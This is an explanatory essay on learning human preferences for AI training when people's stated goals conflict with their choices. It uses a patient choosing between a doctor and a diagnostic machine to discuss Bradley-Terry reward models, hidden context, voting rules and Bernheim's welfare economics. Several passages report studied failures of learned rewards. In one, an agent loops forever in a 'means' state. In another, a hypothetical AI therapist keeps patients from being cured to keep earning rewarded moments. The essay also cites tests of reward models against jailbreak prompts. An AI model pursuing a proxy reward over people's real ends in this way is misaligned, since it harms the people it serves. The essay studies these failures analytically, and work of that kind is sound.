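# Learning What People Want When Their Stated Ends Conflict with Their Chosen Means

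## How a person's ends and chosen means can conflict

People often choose a poor way to get what they want. They want lower carbon emissions but vote against the tax that would cut them, or they want an accurate diagnosis but go to the less accurate doctor. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about what such choices mean. The disagreement now matters in practice because developers train many AI systems on records of people's choices, and they have to assume something about what each choice is evidence of.

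An *end* here is an outcome that a person says they want for its own sake. A *means* is the option, procedure or institution that the person chooses to reach that end. Dietrich and List credit a similar distinction to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who in 1963 separated "extrinsic" from "intrinsic" preference, which roughly mean wanting something for a further reason and wanting it for itself. Whether something is an end or a means can depend on the person. A diagnosis is an end for a patient who wants to know what is wrong with her, and a means for the surgeon who has to decide whether to operate.

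### A patient, a doctor and a machine

Suppose a patient wants the right diagnosis and says so. She can see a human doctor, who is right 80% of the time, or use a diagnostic machine. The machine is right 90% of the time if it works as its makers describe, and 50% of the time if it does not. She trusts the makers' description with probability t, and she chooses the doctor.

Whether this choice conflicts with her end depends on t. The machine's expected accuracy is the average of the two cases, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is:

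t × 0.9 + (1 − t) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.4t

She expects the machine to be right 50% of the time if she has no trust in its description, 70% if she thinks the description is as likely to be true as false, and 90% if she trusts it fully. If she cares only about accuracy, she should choose the machine when 0.5 + 0.4t is greater than 0.8, which means when t is above 0.75. This threshold is fairly high for a machine described as ten points more accurate than the doctor. She would gain those ten points if the description is true but lose thirty if it is false, so she needs better than three-to-one odds that it is true.

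The numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's diagnostic tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. A patient who reads that figure still has to judge whether it will hold for her illness at her clinic, and t stands for that judgement.

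Many people trust a doctor's judgment over AI. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, Kirchberger (2026) asked 524 American adults which arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis. Of these, 62.8% chose a doctor relying on their own expertise, 26.7% chose a doctor who diagnoses first and then checks with AI, and 7.8% chose an AI diagnosis that a doctor then reviews. The question gave no accuracy figures, so the survey doesn't show how much accuracy people would give up for the arrangement they trust most. The respondents also came from a commercial web panel, and about two-thirds were men.

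Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use*, asked 36 patients in Germany who were awaiting hip replacements whether they would prefer better information from an AI with no physician contact or worse information from a physician. On average they leaned slightly to moderately towards the physician, even though they were told explicitly that the AI's information would be better. The sample was small, and the question concerned explanations given before surgery rather than diagnosis.

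### Four explanations of one choice

The patient in the example may have made an *error of reasoning*. Suppose her trust in the description is t = 0.9. By her own estimate, the machine is then right 86% of the time, six percentage points more than the doctor, yet she picks the doctor. Perhaps she compared the machine's bad case, 50%, with the doctor's 80% and didn't weigh how unlikely she thinks the bad case is. Other errors are harder to spot. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found in five experiments that people resist medical AI partly because algorithms seem like a black box to them, and partly because they wrongly feel they understand how human doctors decide. The doctor's reasoning is largely hidden from the patient too, but she doesn't notice.

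The choice may instead rest on a *belief about the means*, such as distrust. With t = 0.6, the machine's expected accuracy is 74%, and the doctor is the better choice. Her end and her means then seem to conflict only to an observer who assumes the makers' description is right. The belief may also concern the patient herself. *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni and Bonezzi, 2019) found that people doubt whether an AI provider can take account of their particular circumstances, and that resistance disappeared when the care was framed as personalised. Someone can accept that a machine is right 90% of the time on average and still think that she is one of the exceptions. Distrust of a means may also affect choices outside medicine, such as votes on carbon taxes.

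A belief can be hard to tell from an error. For example, the false sense of understanding that Cadario and colleagues describe is a belief, and it misleads people. A workable test is whether the choice follows from what the person believes. If it does, any fault lies in the belief, not in her reasoning.

A patient can also place a *value on the means itself*. She may want a person to examine her, to explain the result and to answer for it, and she may be willing to pay for that in accuracy. Write h for the amount she would give up. The doctor is then worth 0.8 + h to her, and she should choose the machine only when

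t > 0.75 + 2.5h

If she would give up four percentage points of accuracy to see a human (h = 0.04), the trust she needs rises from 0.75 to 0.85. At h = 0.10, the required trust reaches 1, so even with complete trust she would only rate the machine equal to the doctor.

There is some evidence that h is above zero for many people. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020), participants chose repeatedly among providers that differed in price, in accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and in whether they were human. Participants were less likely to choose a machine even when accuracy and price were held fixed. Whether the provider was human affected their choices slightly more than accuracy did over that range, and far more than price did. This may reflect a taste for human care, but participants who assumed the machine was less accurate than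 stated would have produced the same result.

 A taste for human care is therefore one reading of the result, and distrust is another.

The apparent taste for human providers has limits. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined three of the 2019 experiments, in which participants rated a human provider against a machine on a seven-point scale. A rating of 4 meant indifference, and higher ratings favoured the machine. When the experimenters described the machine as more accurate, average ratings ranged from 4.64 to 5.97. Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always refuse AI, only that being human is one attribute that people trade off against others. Both accounts fit an h that is real but that a large enough gap in accuracy can outweigh, so the two sides are closer than the exchange suggests.

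Finally, the patient may have *stated an end that she does not really hold*. She may say she wants accuracy because that is what a sensible patient says, when she cares little about it and wants reassurance or to get the appointment over with. One check would be to offer her two human doctors at the same price, one right 80% of the time and the other 90%. If she wants accuracy, she will choose the second, whatever she thinks of machines; otherwise, she has no particular reason to.

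All four patients leave the same record: doctor chosen, machine rejected. They need quite different things from an AI system that advises them.

| Explanation | Numbers that produce the choice | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| Error of reasoning | t = 0.9, h = 0: machine 86%, doctor 80% | Show her the comparison and let her choose again |
| Belief about the means | t = 0.6, h = 0: machine 74%, doctor 80% | Give her evidence about the machine's record; if there is none, help her see the doctor |
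| Value placed on the means | t = 0.9, h = 0.10: machine 86%, doctor worth 90% | Accept the choice, and look for a more accurate doctor or one who uses the machine |
| Stated end not really held | Any t; accuracy counts for little | Ask what she wants from the visit |

A mismatched response can be useless or harmful. Going over the arithmetic with the distrustful patient achieves nothing, because she has already done it correctly. Being steered to the machine gains the patient who made an error six points of expected accuracy, but it leaves the patient who values a human doctor four points worse off by her own reckoning.

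The adviser cannot tell which patient is which from the single choice. If the patient reasons correctly and cares about accuracy, the choice shows only that t is no higher than 0.75 + 2.5h. This could be because her trust is low, or because her trust is high and she strongly wants a human. If she has made an error, the choice does not establish even that limit on t.

### Stated and revealed preference

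Economists distinguish the two kinds of evidence in the example. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want when asked, here an accurate diagnosis. A *revealed preference* is what a person's choices, taken at face value, imply they want, here the doctor over the machine.

The second idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed to base the theory of consumer behaviour on choices alone, without pleasure or other states of mind. According to Guala's *Preferences*, Samuelson needed only a modest consistency condition, that someone who selects one batch of goods over a second does not at the same time select the second over the first. The phrase "revealed preference" dates from 1948. In its simplest form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the method counts one option as at least as good as another for a person if the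 person chooses it from some set that contains both.

Samuelson's theory assumed that consumers have perfect information about what they are choosing. Guala drops that assumption in an example of two men who go to the same pizzeria. Vincent goes because he likes it best, while Tony prefers a different one but believes it is closed tonight, so they behave identically despite having opposite preferences. An economist could tell them apart by adding beliefs to the theory, but would then have to find out what each man believes, and inferring that from his behaviour requires already knowing his preferences. The same circularity arises in inferring the patient's t and h.

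When we ask people what they want, we still have to decide how to interpret their answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between treating an answer as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind and treating it as one more piece of behaviour. The patient's statement that she wants accuracy is strong evidence about her end if we treat it as a report. If we treat it as behaviour, we have to explain it just as we have to explain her choice, and she might have said it because she wanted to sound sensible.

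### From choices to a score

*Preference data* are records of which of two or more options people chose or rated higher, collected to train AI systems. For a chatbot, the options are usually two answers to the same request. Some interfaces require a choice, some allow a tie, and some ask only for a thumbs up or down. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models with human feedback that in practice almost everyone trains on pairs of answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

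Developers use these pairs to train a *reward model*, a model that gives each option a number. The standard link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores of options A and B, and exp(r) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Taking the exponential turns any score, including a negative one, into a positive number. The probability that a person chooses A is A's share of the sum of exp(rA) and exp(rB). Equal scores give each option a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives A about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change them.

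Training uses the formula to infer scores from choices. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose 100 patients face the decision in the example and 75 choose the doctor. The best fit makes exp(r) three times as large for the doctor as for the machine, which puts the doctor's score about 1.10 points ahead. The gap is the same whether all 75 distrusted the machine or all 75 made arithmetic mistakes, because the calculation uses only the patients' choices and not what they said they wanted.

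A language model then produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization, a newer method, learns from the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, trace this approach to revealed preference theory. Of the 94 papers they read on aligning AI with human values, 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% never define or describe values. They found the papers by following citations to four well-known works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so the sample probably leans towards the practice they criticise, though the practice is still common.

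An assistant trained on those 100 patients' choices would lean towards recommending the doctor, even to a patient who cares only about accuracy, trusts the machine at t = 0.9, and could expect it to be six points more accurate.

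## What a single-score reward model learns from such choices

The Bradley-Terry formula reduces the choices of those 100 patients to one gap between two scores. That works only if four things are true of the people choosing:

- Each option has one score, and the score is the same for everyone.
- Choices are transitive: if people tend to choose A over B and B over C, they also tend to choose A over C. The formula even fixes how strongly, because gaps add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A has to beat C 88% of the time.
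- Other options make no difference. The odds between A and B depend on their two scores, whatever else is on offer.
- Nothing outside the record affects the choice.

Real data break these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical account of preference learning, lists two common violations: people's choices can be circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and annotators (the people who rate a system's answers) want different things.

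The formula can tolerate some unrecorded influences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that if these influences add the same kind of random noise to every option, the fitted scores still rank the options by their average worth to people. Distrust of a diagnostic machine violates this condition because it lowers the machine's appeal without changing the doctor's.

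### Trust that the record leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but never reaches the reward model. Their examples include who the annotator was, which of two objectives she judged by, and lapses in her reasoning. A patient's trust in a machine also fits the definition.

Suppose half the patients trust the makers' description of the machine with t = 0.9 and the other half with t = 0.5. All of them want only accuracy. Each chooses the machine with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the logistic function, where x is 20 times the lead in accuracy she expects the machine to have over the doctor.

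| Patients | Expected accuracy of machine | Lead over doctor | x | Share choosing machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.9 | 86% | +6 points | +1.2 | 77% |
| t = 0.5 | 70% | −10 points | −2.0 | 12% |
| All, pooled | | | −0.23 (fitted) | 44% |

The reward model learns only from the choices, and 44% of patients choose the machine. The score gap that best fits this share is about −0.23, a small lead for the doctor. But if the description is true, the machine is right 90% of the time, ten percentage points more often than the doctor. That makes the gap +2 on the one end that every patient holds, and 88% would choose the machine if they all knew this.

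So the score has the wrong sign, even though it reproduces the pooled choices exactly. The patients' gaps average −0.4. The score differs from this average because the logistic curve flattens at its ends, so strong distrust shifts the pooled percentage less than proportionally.

The same 44% could also come from quite different patients. The machine would get that share if everyone had t = 0.72, or if everyone trusted the machine completely but would give up about eleven points of accuracy to see a human. Evidence that convinced everyone the description is true would double the machine's share to 88% in the first population but leave it unchanged in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no learning method, even with unlimited comparisons, can always recover how options rank by average worth when some of the context is hidden.

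Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students a lot. Unlike these two groups of students, the patients don't have conflicting interests, but the fitted score still steers all of them away from what they want.

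Trust can also affect whose choices are recorded. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, consider medical experts who ask a chatbot about niche topics and also like answers full of jargon. Their expertise influences both the answers they see and the ones they prefer, so a model that ignores it will misjudge what other people would choose. Something similar would happen if distrustful patients avoided the app that collects the choices. Suppose 80% of the recorded choices came from patients with t = 0.9. Even if no patient changed her mind, the machine's share of the choices would rise to 64%, and its fitted score would move from 0.23 below the doctor's to 0.57 above it.

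### An option nobody ranks first can decide the winner

Now suppose patients can choose among three arrangements: the machine alone (M), the doctor alone (H), and the machine with a doctor who can veto its diagnosis (V). Sixty per cent rank them M, V, H. The other 40% don't trust the machine by itself and rank them V, H, M.

| Pair | Share choosing the first option | Share the fitted scores predict |
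|---|---|---|
| M against V | 60% | 42% |
| M against H | 60% | 78% |
| V against H | 100% | 82% |

V's average win rate against the other two options is 0.7, M's is 0.6 and H's is 0.2. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for V, 1.24 for M and 0 for H, so a system trained on them favours the veto, even though a 60% majority prefers M to V. If the developers drop H from the data, M scores 0.41 higher than V.

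If an option won more often in the data than the scores predicted, raising its score would improve the fit. So at the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. For example, V's predicted rates of 58% and 82% average 70%, as do its actual rates of 40% and 100%. An option with a higher score also has a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the options by their average win rates.

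This way of ranking candidates is a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) proved that Bradley-Terry training applies it across hidden contexts. Most later discussion of the rule in AI training stems from their theorem, but the mathematics is older. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the matching of win rates to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results and credits Anderson and colleagues (2009) with a theorem close to the modern one. In the 2023 theorem, a patient's level of trust plays the role of a voter's identity, so training counts the choices made at each level as that voter's votes.

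Halpern and colleagues state the result for any mix of comparisons, with each option's win rate measured against options drawn as often as the developers drew them. In the example, V outscores M only if H makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Nobody ranks H, the doctor alone, first, but how often the developers include it determines whether V or M scores higher.

Near-duplicates have the same effect. A language model that generates candidate answers may produce ten paraphrases of one answer and only one version of another, and each paraphrase counts as a separate opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to answers that have many others close to them. Developers who use it have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

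The veto may still be the better recommendation, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% rank the machine alone last. The Borda count tends to favour options that most people can accept, though critics say it also favours bland options over distinctive ones. It is difficult to infer ends and means from the scores, however, because they don't show that the 40% rank the machine alone last out of distrust. If those people came to trust the machine, the reason for the compromise might disappear.

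The Borda result has limits. Some developers reduce each pair to its majority winner before training, which Halpern and colleagues connect to the Copeland rule, a different voting rule that ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Here it would choose M. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that training respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This is only limited reassurance, because the "majority" on a pair is then one person's opinion.

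Direct preference optimization (DPO) produces the same ranking as the Borda count if everyone ranks all the options and the language model starts out equally likely to give each of them. But Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, found that once the model's starting tendencies count as part of the rule, DPO violates two conditions that the standard probabilistic form of Borda satisfies. Both conditions concern how the outcome should respond when new voters join.

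All of this assumes that training can give each option whatever score fits best. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. Ge and colleagues proved that a simple model of this kind can rank two options in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better (Halpern and colleagues also review this theorem). Such a model could rank the doctor alone above the veto, even though no patient does.

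### Means scored as ends

The patients' choices so far concern a single decision. When a system acts over many steps, people also judge each step by what they expect to follow from it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook more vegetables. If she eats them only for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. A reward model given only her choice may score vegetables highly in both cases.

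Their argument uses two quantities for each state of the world. The *reward* of a state is what it is worth to the person in itself. Its *value* also counts the rewards she expects later, measured against the long-run average. An unpleasant test that leads to a diagnosis has a low reward and a high value.

Suppose a person compares two short clips of a system's behaviour. In the model that Marklund and colleagues adopt, she judges each clip by the rewards during it plus the value of its final state. Standard reward learning assumes that she counts only the rewards during the clip, so it mistakes the future rewards she hopes for as rewards within the clip.

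The simplest case is a pair of one-step clips that start in the same state and end in different states, A and B. The starting state contributes equally to both clips and cancels out. Her choice then depends on

value(A) − value(B)

while the reward model explains the choice by

fitted reward(A) − fitted reward(B)

With unlimited data, the best fit makes the two differences equal. If such comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain, then for every state

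fitted reward = value + a constant

This is their Theorem 2. Adding a constant doesn't change any preference between courses of action, so the trained system treats the value of each state as its reward. The proof holds even if the person's expectations are wrong. If she wrongly believes that a machine's diagnosis leads to bad treatment, that belief becomes part of the fitted reward.

A three-state example shows how much damage this can do. The system starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. From there it can try to reach a means state, which has a reward of −1, and from the means state it can go on to an end state with a large reward. After the end state it returns to the ordinary state. It can stay in the means state as long as it likes. With a reward of 20 for the end and a one-in-fifteen chance that each attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds, both figures that Marklund and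 colleagues use in their illustrations, the formulas give these numbers:

| State | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 16.8 |
| End | 20 | 18.9 |

Under the true rewards, the best policy always moves on. A full round takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the ordinary state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.1 per step. The fitted rewards give the same round about 2.1 per step, but they give 16.8 per step for staying in the means state, so the trained system goes there and never leaves. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can produce.

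At these odds, the theorem holds for any end worth more than about 1.08, so the result doesn't depend on the large prize. Partial confusion can also trap the system. If the learned reward mixes the true reward with the value, a weight of about 13% on the value is enough in this example. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed weight above zero is enough if the prize is large and the end state is hard to revisit.

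In medicine, the means state could be a course of unpleasant tests and the end state a diagnosis. Patients choose the tests because they expect to learn what is wrong. A system that has learned to treat testing as good in itself would keep ordering tests and never settle on a diagnosis. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It keeps getting patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, because curing them would end the rewarded moments.

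Some evidence comes from Atari games, on which Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues explain this by their theory, since the top of the ladder is useful, easy to stay at and worth nothing by itself. They are more cautious about *Private Eye*, where an agent paced below a suspect's window without catching him, because the learned reward model may have given high reward to near misses.

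The three-state theorem applies only to its own example, and Marklund and colleagues say that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mix of reward and value. The trap is likely when the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat but worse than average in itself. The danger is greater for a system that manages someone's care over months than for an assistant that answers one question about doctors, which can overrate a means but has no chance to keep repeating it.

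Testing a reward model on unseen choices would not reliably catch the problem. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks. On new pairs from the same source, the models picked the preferred behaviour 93% to 98% of the time, but robots trained on those rewards often did badly. The itch-scratching robot succeeded in 1% of trials, against 97% for a robot trained on the true reward. The feeding robot learned to bring the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, because in its data moving further in that direction usually meant getting closer to the mouth. The preferences came from a known reward and simulated behaviour, with no distrust or human error, so this failure has a different cause from the confusion of means with ends. But it shows that predicting choices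 well is weak evidence that a reward matches the end.

### What other preference models repair

The most direct way to handle hidden context is to record it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues note in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that annotators agree on only about 65% of paired comparisons, often because the request leaves out who is asking and why. Their reward model takes a description of the context, the request and the answer. To test it, they built more than 20,000 examples, paired so that the better answer in one context was the worse answer in the other. A model without the context got 51% right, about chance. With the context it got 87%, and a version trained on such pairs got 98.5%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, and the researchers designed them to be easy once the context was known, so accuracy on real conversations will be lower.

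Pitis and colleagues also proved that the model's error is at most the error it makes when it has the right context plus the error from guessing the context wrongly. Improving predictions within each context therefore reduces much of the problem to identifying the context.

For the patients, that means asking about trust. A model that knows t would learn a gap of +1.2 for patients with t = 0.9 and −2 for those with t = 0.5. Neither is the +2 that fits their shared end. To reach that figure, the developers have to assume that the gap changes steadily with trust. The two groups then lie on the line

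gap = 8t − 6

which gives +2 at t = 1. This works in the example because trust is the only thing that differs between the groups, and because the description is true. Knowing that it is true takes evidence about the machine, which no record of preferences contains.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, similarly fit a person's rewards and expectations as separate quantities, but for behaviour over many steps. In their example, someone wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, so she prefers a clip in which it moves left. Standard learning can mistake her false belief for a liking for the left side. The two-part model represents the belief as part of her expectations and recovers her goal of reaching the treasure quickly. This works because the model assumes a particular formula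 for how goals and beliefs combine in a choice. Without some such assumption, behaviour alone is not enough to separate values from errors.

A less ambitious precaution is to show people complete episodes, so they have to predict less of the outcome. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) collects preferences over whole trajectories, partly because shorter segments make it easier to misread what people want. Its method starts from a reward function written by a person and uses preferences to correct it where it is too high. In test environments, the method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The labels came from a simulated Bradley-Terry chooser, so the experiments don't test what happens when people are mistaken about the means.

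*Distributional* models give each option a spread of scores instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested theirs on a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The model's input did not indicate which standard applied. The researchers measured the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explained. With one version of the model, it was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture suggested that the mixed data left out something important.

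The researchers also used prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model that judged each answer by the low end of its range of scores did so for 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66% rather than 68%. Without this caution about answers whose scores varied, the same distributional model did worse than the ordinary one, at 32%, so the improvement came from the caution.

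That caution is better suited to harmful answers than to the patients. The machine's advantage over the doctor ranges from −2 to +1.2 across patients. A cautious system would act on the −2 and send everyone to the doctor, including the patients who trust a machine that works.

It is also unclear whether the spread can be learned at all. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary. Halpern and colleagues describe work in which two comparisons from each annotator are enough, under mild conditions. The patient example shows why a second answer helps. If each patient is asked twice, about 30% will choose the machine both times when half have t = 0.9 and half have t = 0.5, but only about 20% will when everyone has t = 0.72.

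But repeated choices show only that the patients differ. Suppose they all trust the machine completely, but half would give up four points of accuracy to see a human and the other half would give up twenty. The share choosing the machine twice is again 30%. A developer with that figure would still not know whether to offer evidence about the machine or more appointments with doctors.

*General preference models* drop the requirement that choices be transitive. Suppose a third of patients rank the three arrangements M > V > H, a third V > H > M, and a third H > M > V. Two-thirds then choose M over V, two-thirds choose V over H, and two-thirds choose H over M. Each patient's choices are transitive, but the pooled choices form a cycle. If each arrangement gets a single score, the best-fitting scores are all equal and predict an even split on every pair.

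A general preference model gives each option several numbers and computes a result for each pair from both sets, so it can represent the circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that any fixed-size model of this kind fails on some circles when another option beats everything in them. They solved this problem by adding an ordinary score to the circular part. With a small language model as its base, the combined model improved results on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by a modest 1.23%, though the test was not designed around conflicts between ends and means.

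Pooled data can also contain a circle even if every individual is consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that the circles earlier researchers found in language models' own preferences come from a mixture of individually consistent orderings. If the same is true of patients, a circle may reflect disagreement among them rather than a mistake to correct.

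### Which preference should count

Once a model stores preferences pair by pair, developers need another way to choose what the system does. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. For the circular choices, it gives each arrangement a third of the time. For the earlier patients, who split 60 to 40, it chooses M every time, whereas Bradley-Terry training chose V from the same rankings. Holliday and colleagues proved that with this method, an answer can become less likely after someone moves it up in their ranking, if training ties the system only loosely to its starting behaviour.

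M and V win under different rules, and both results are calculated correctly. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs training formulas that correspond to different voting rules, so that developers can explicitly choose the rule they want. They can't settle that choice by collecting more data. Halpern and colleagues write that such questions "cannot be resolved within the training objective alone".

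One way to choose between the rules is to ask which leaves people best off. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Gölz and colleagues that, among methods that see only anonymous paired choices, Nash learning comes close to the smallest possible worst-case loss of average welfare. The proof measures welfare as the average of the rewards that produced the choices. For a patient with t = 0.5, that reward puts the machine ten points of accuracy below the doctor, when it is really ten points above. The guarantee protects her from a rule that ignores her choices, but not from her mistaken belief about the machine.

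A model that accounts for her level of trust scores the machine 2 below the doctor, but the same model evaluated at full trust scores it 2 above. The lower score predicts what she would choose today, and the higher score predicts what she would choose if she believed a description that is true. She has never said which score she wants her assistant to act on.

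## The view that choices should decide

One long-established answer in economics is to act on the lower score, because it matches what the patient would choose. On this view, her choice of the doctor sets the standard, and her statement that she wants accuracy is only evidence of what she might choose in other situations.

The first argument for letting choices decide is that they have consequences. A patient who chooses the doctor has to live with the doctor's diagnosis, but she gives up nothing by telling a survey that she wants accuracy. Saying that she wants an accurate diagnosis also doesn't settle how many points of accuracy she would trade for a human examination or an earlier appointment, which she has to decide when she chooses between two real appointments. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, argues that people weigh everything they care about only when something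 calls for it, such as a choice or a question about their well-being. An adviser has to pick an option for the patient, so the weighing she does when she picks for herself is the most relevant. Experiments that compare statements with choices can test how reliable each is, but part of the case for choices rests on principle.

Anyone who overrules her choice needs another standard to judge it by. If she understands both options and still picks the doctor, an observer who calls the machine better is giving accuracy more weight than she does. Bernheim gives two reasons to prefer her weighting: it is her life, and only she experiences it from the inside.

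The observer might answer that he is serving her true objectives, which her choices express badly. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, doubts that choices could reveal them. Suppose a man can split a prize equally with a partner or keep it all, and he splits it to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happiest if someone else made him keep it all, because he would get the money without the guilt. But if we let him hand the decision to that person, he might feel just as guilty about choosing to hand it over. Similarly, a patient might choose the doctor only because she would blame herself if she picked the machine and it was wrong. She might be better off if the hospital assigned her the machine, but we could not learn this from her choices.

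The example also shows a drawback of the view, under which choices can diverge from well-being without anyone noticing. Bernheim responds by defining welfare in terms of choice. He offers three possible justifications: choices may be a good proxy for well-being, a general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government, or choice may deserve respect in itself. The first two are factual claims that could be false, and a critic can simply reject the third.

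### A ranking built from conflicting choices

People's choices also conflict with one another. A patient choosing between the machine and the doctor might pick whichever is listed first. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, worked out what an observer can still conclude from such choices.

They describe each choice situation by its set of options and an "ancillary condition", which other economists call a *frame*. A frame is a feature of the situation that can change the choice without changing the options, such as the order of a list, a default, or the time at which the person decides. To tell a frame from a feature of an option, they suggest imagining that a planner chooses on the person's behalf. If the planner picks a red car, the person still gets a red car, so the colour is a feature of the option. The order in which she would have read the options is not part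 of what she gets, so it belongs to the frame. By this test, being examined by a human is a feature of the option, so a patient's preference for human care counts under the standard.

Their ranking is called P*. For two options x and y,

x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available

where "never" covers every situation that the observer counts as relevant, in every frame.

The three arrangements from before are the machine alone (M), the doctor alone (H), and the machine with a doctor who can veto its diagnosis (V). Suppose one patient sees every combination in two orders and chooses as follows.

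| Arrangements on offer | Choice when the order is M, V, H | Choice when the order is H, V, M |
|---|---|---|
| M and H | M | H |
| V and H | V | V |
| M and V | M | V |
| M, V and H | M | V |

V ranks above H because she never chooses the doctor alone when the veto is available. M is unranked against both H and V. An adviser can therefore rule out the doctor alone whenever the veto is available, but has no basis in P* for recommending either V or M over the other.

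Her choices follow the ranking M, V, H in one order and V, H, M in the other. In the earlier example, 60% of patients held the first ranking and 40% held the second, but here one patient holds both. Bernheim and Rangel proved that in cases like this, P* ranks one option above another exactly when it is higher in every frame. If she had chosen the veto over the machine in both orders, and whenever all three options were on offer, P* would rank V above both alternatives. Her changing choice between M and H would then matter only at clinics that don't offer the veto.

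Unranked options are not necessarily equally good. Bernheim gives the example of someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the frame, so owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to that person. Suppose a patient fully trusts a machine's stated accuracy, and would give up four percentage points of accuracy in one frame, and ten in another, to see a human doctor. If the doctor is right 80% of the time, he is worth as much to her as a machine that is right between 84% and 90% of the time. She is better off with a machine that is right 95% of the time than with the doctor, and worse off with one that is right 82% of the time. Only machines with an accuracy between 84% and 90% are unranked against the doctor.

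P* has no cycles, which matters because a ranking that runs in a circle would be useless as a guide. Suppose P* ranked M above V, V above H, and H above M, and the patient were offered all three. She wouldn't choose V, because M is available. She wouldn't choose H, because V is available, and she wouldn't choose M, because H is available. But she has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument rules out longer cycles. It assumes that the person chooses something in every relevant situation, and that the relevant situations include every finite set of options in at least one frame.

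Most data for training AI systems fail the second assumption because they contain only choices between two options. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. With only these choices, P* has a cycle. If the person also chooses a when all three are available, a and c become unranked and the cycle disappears.

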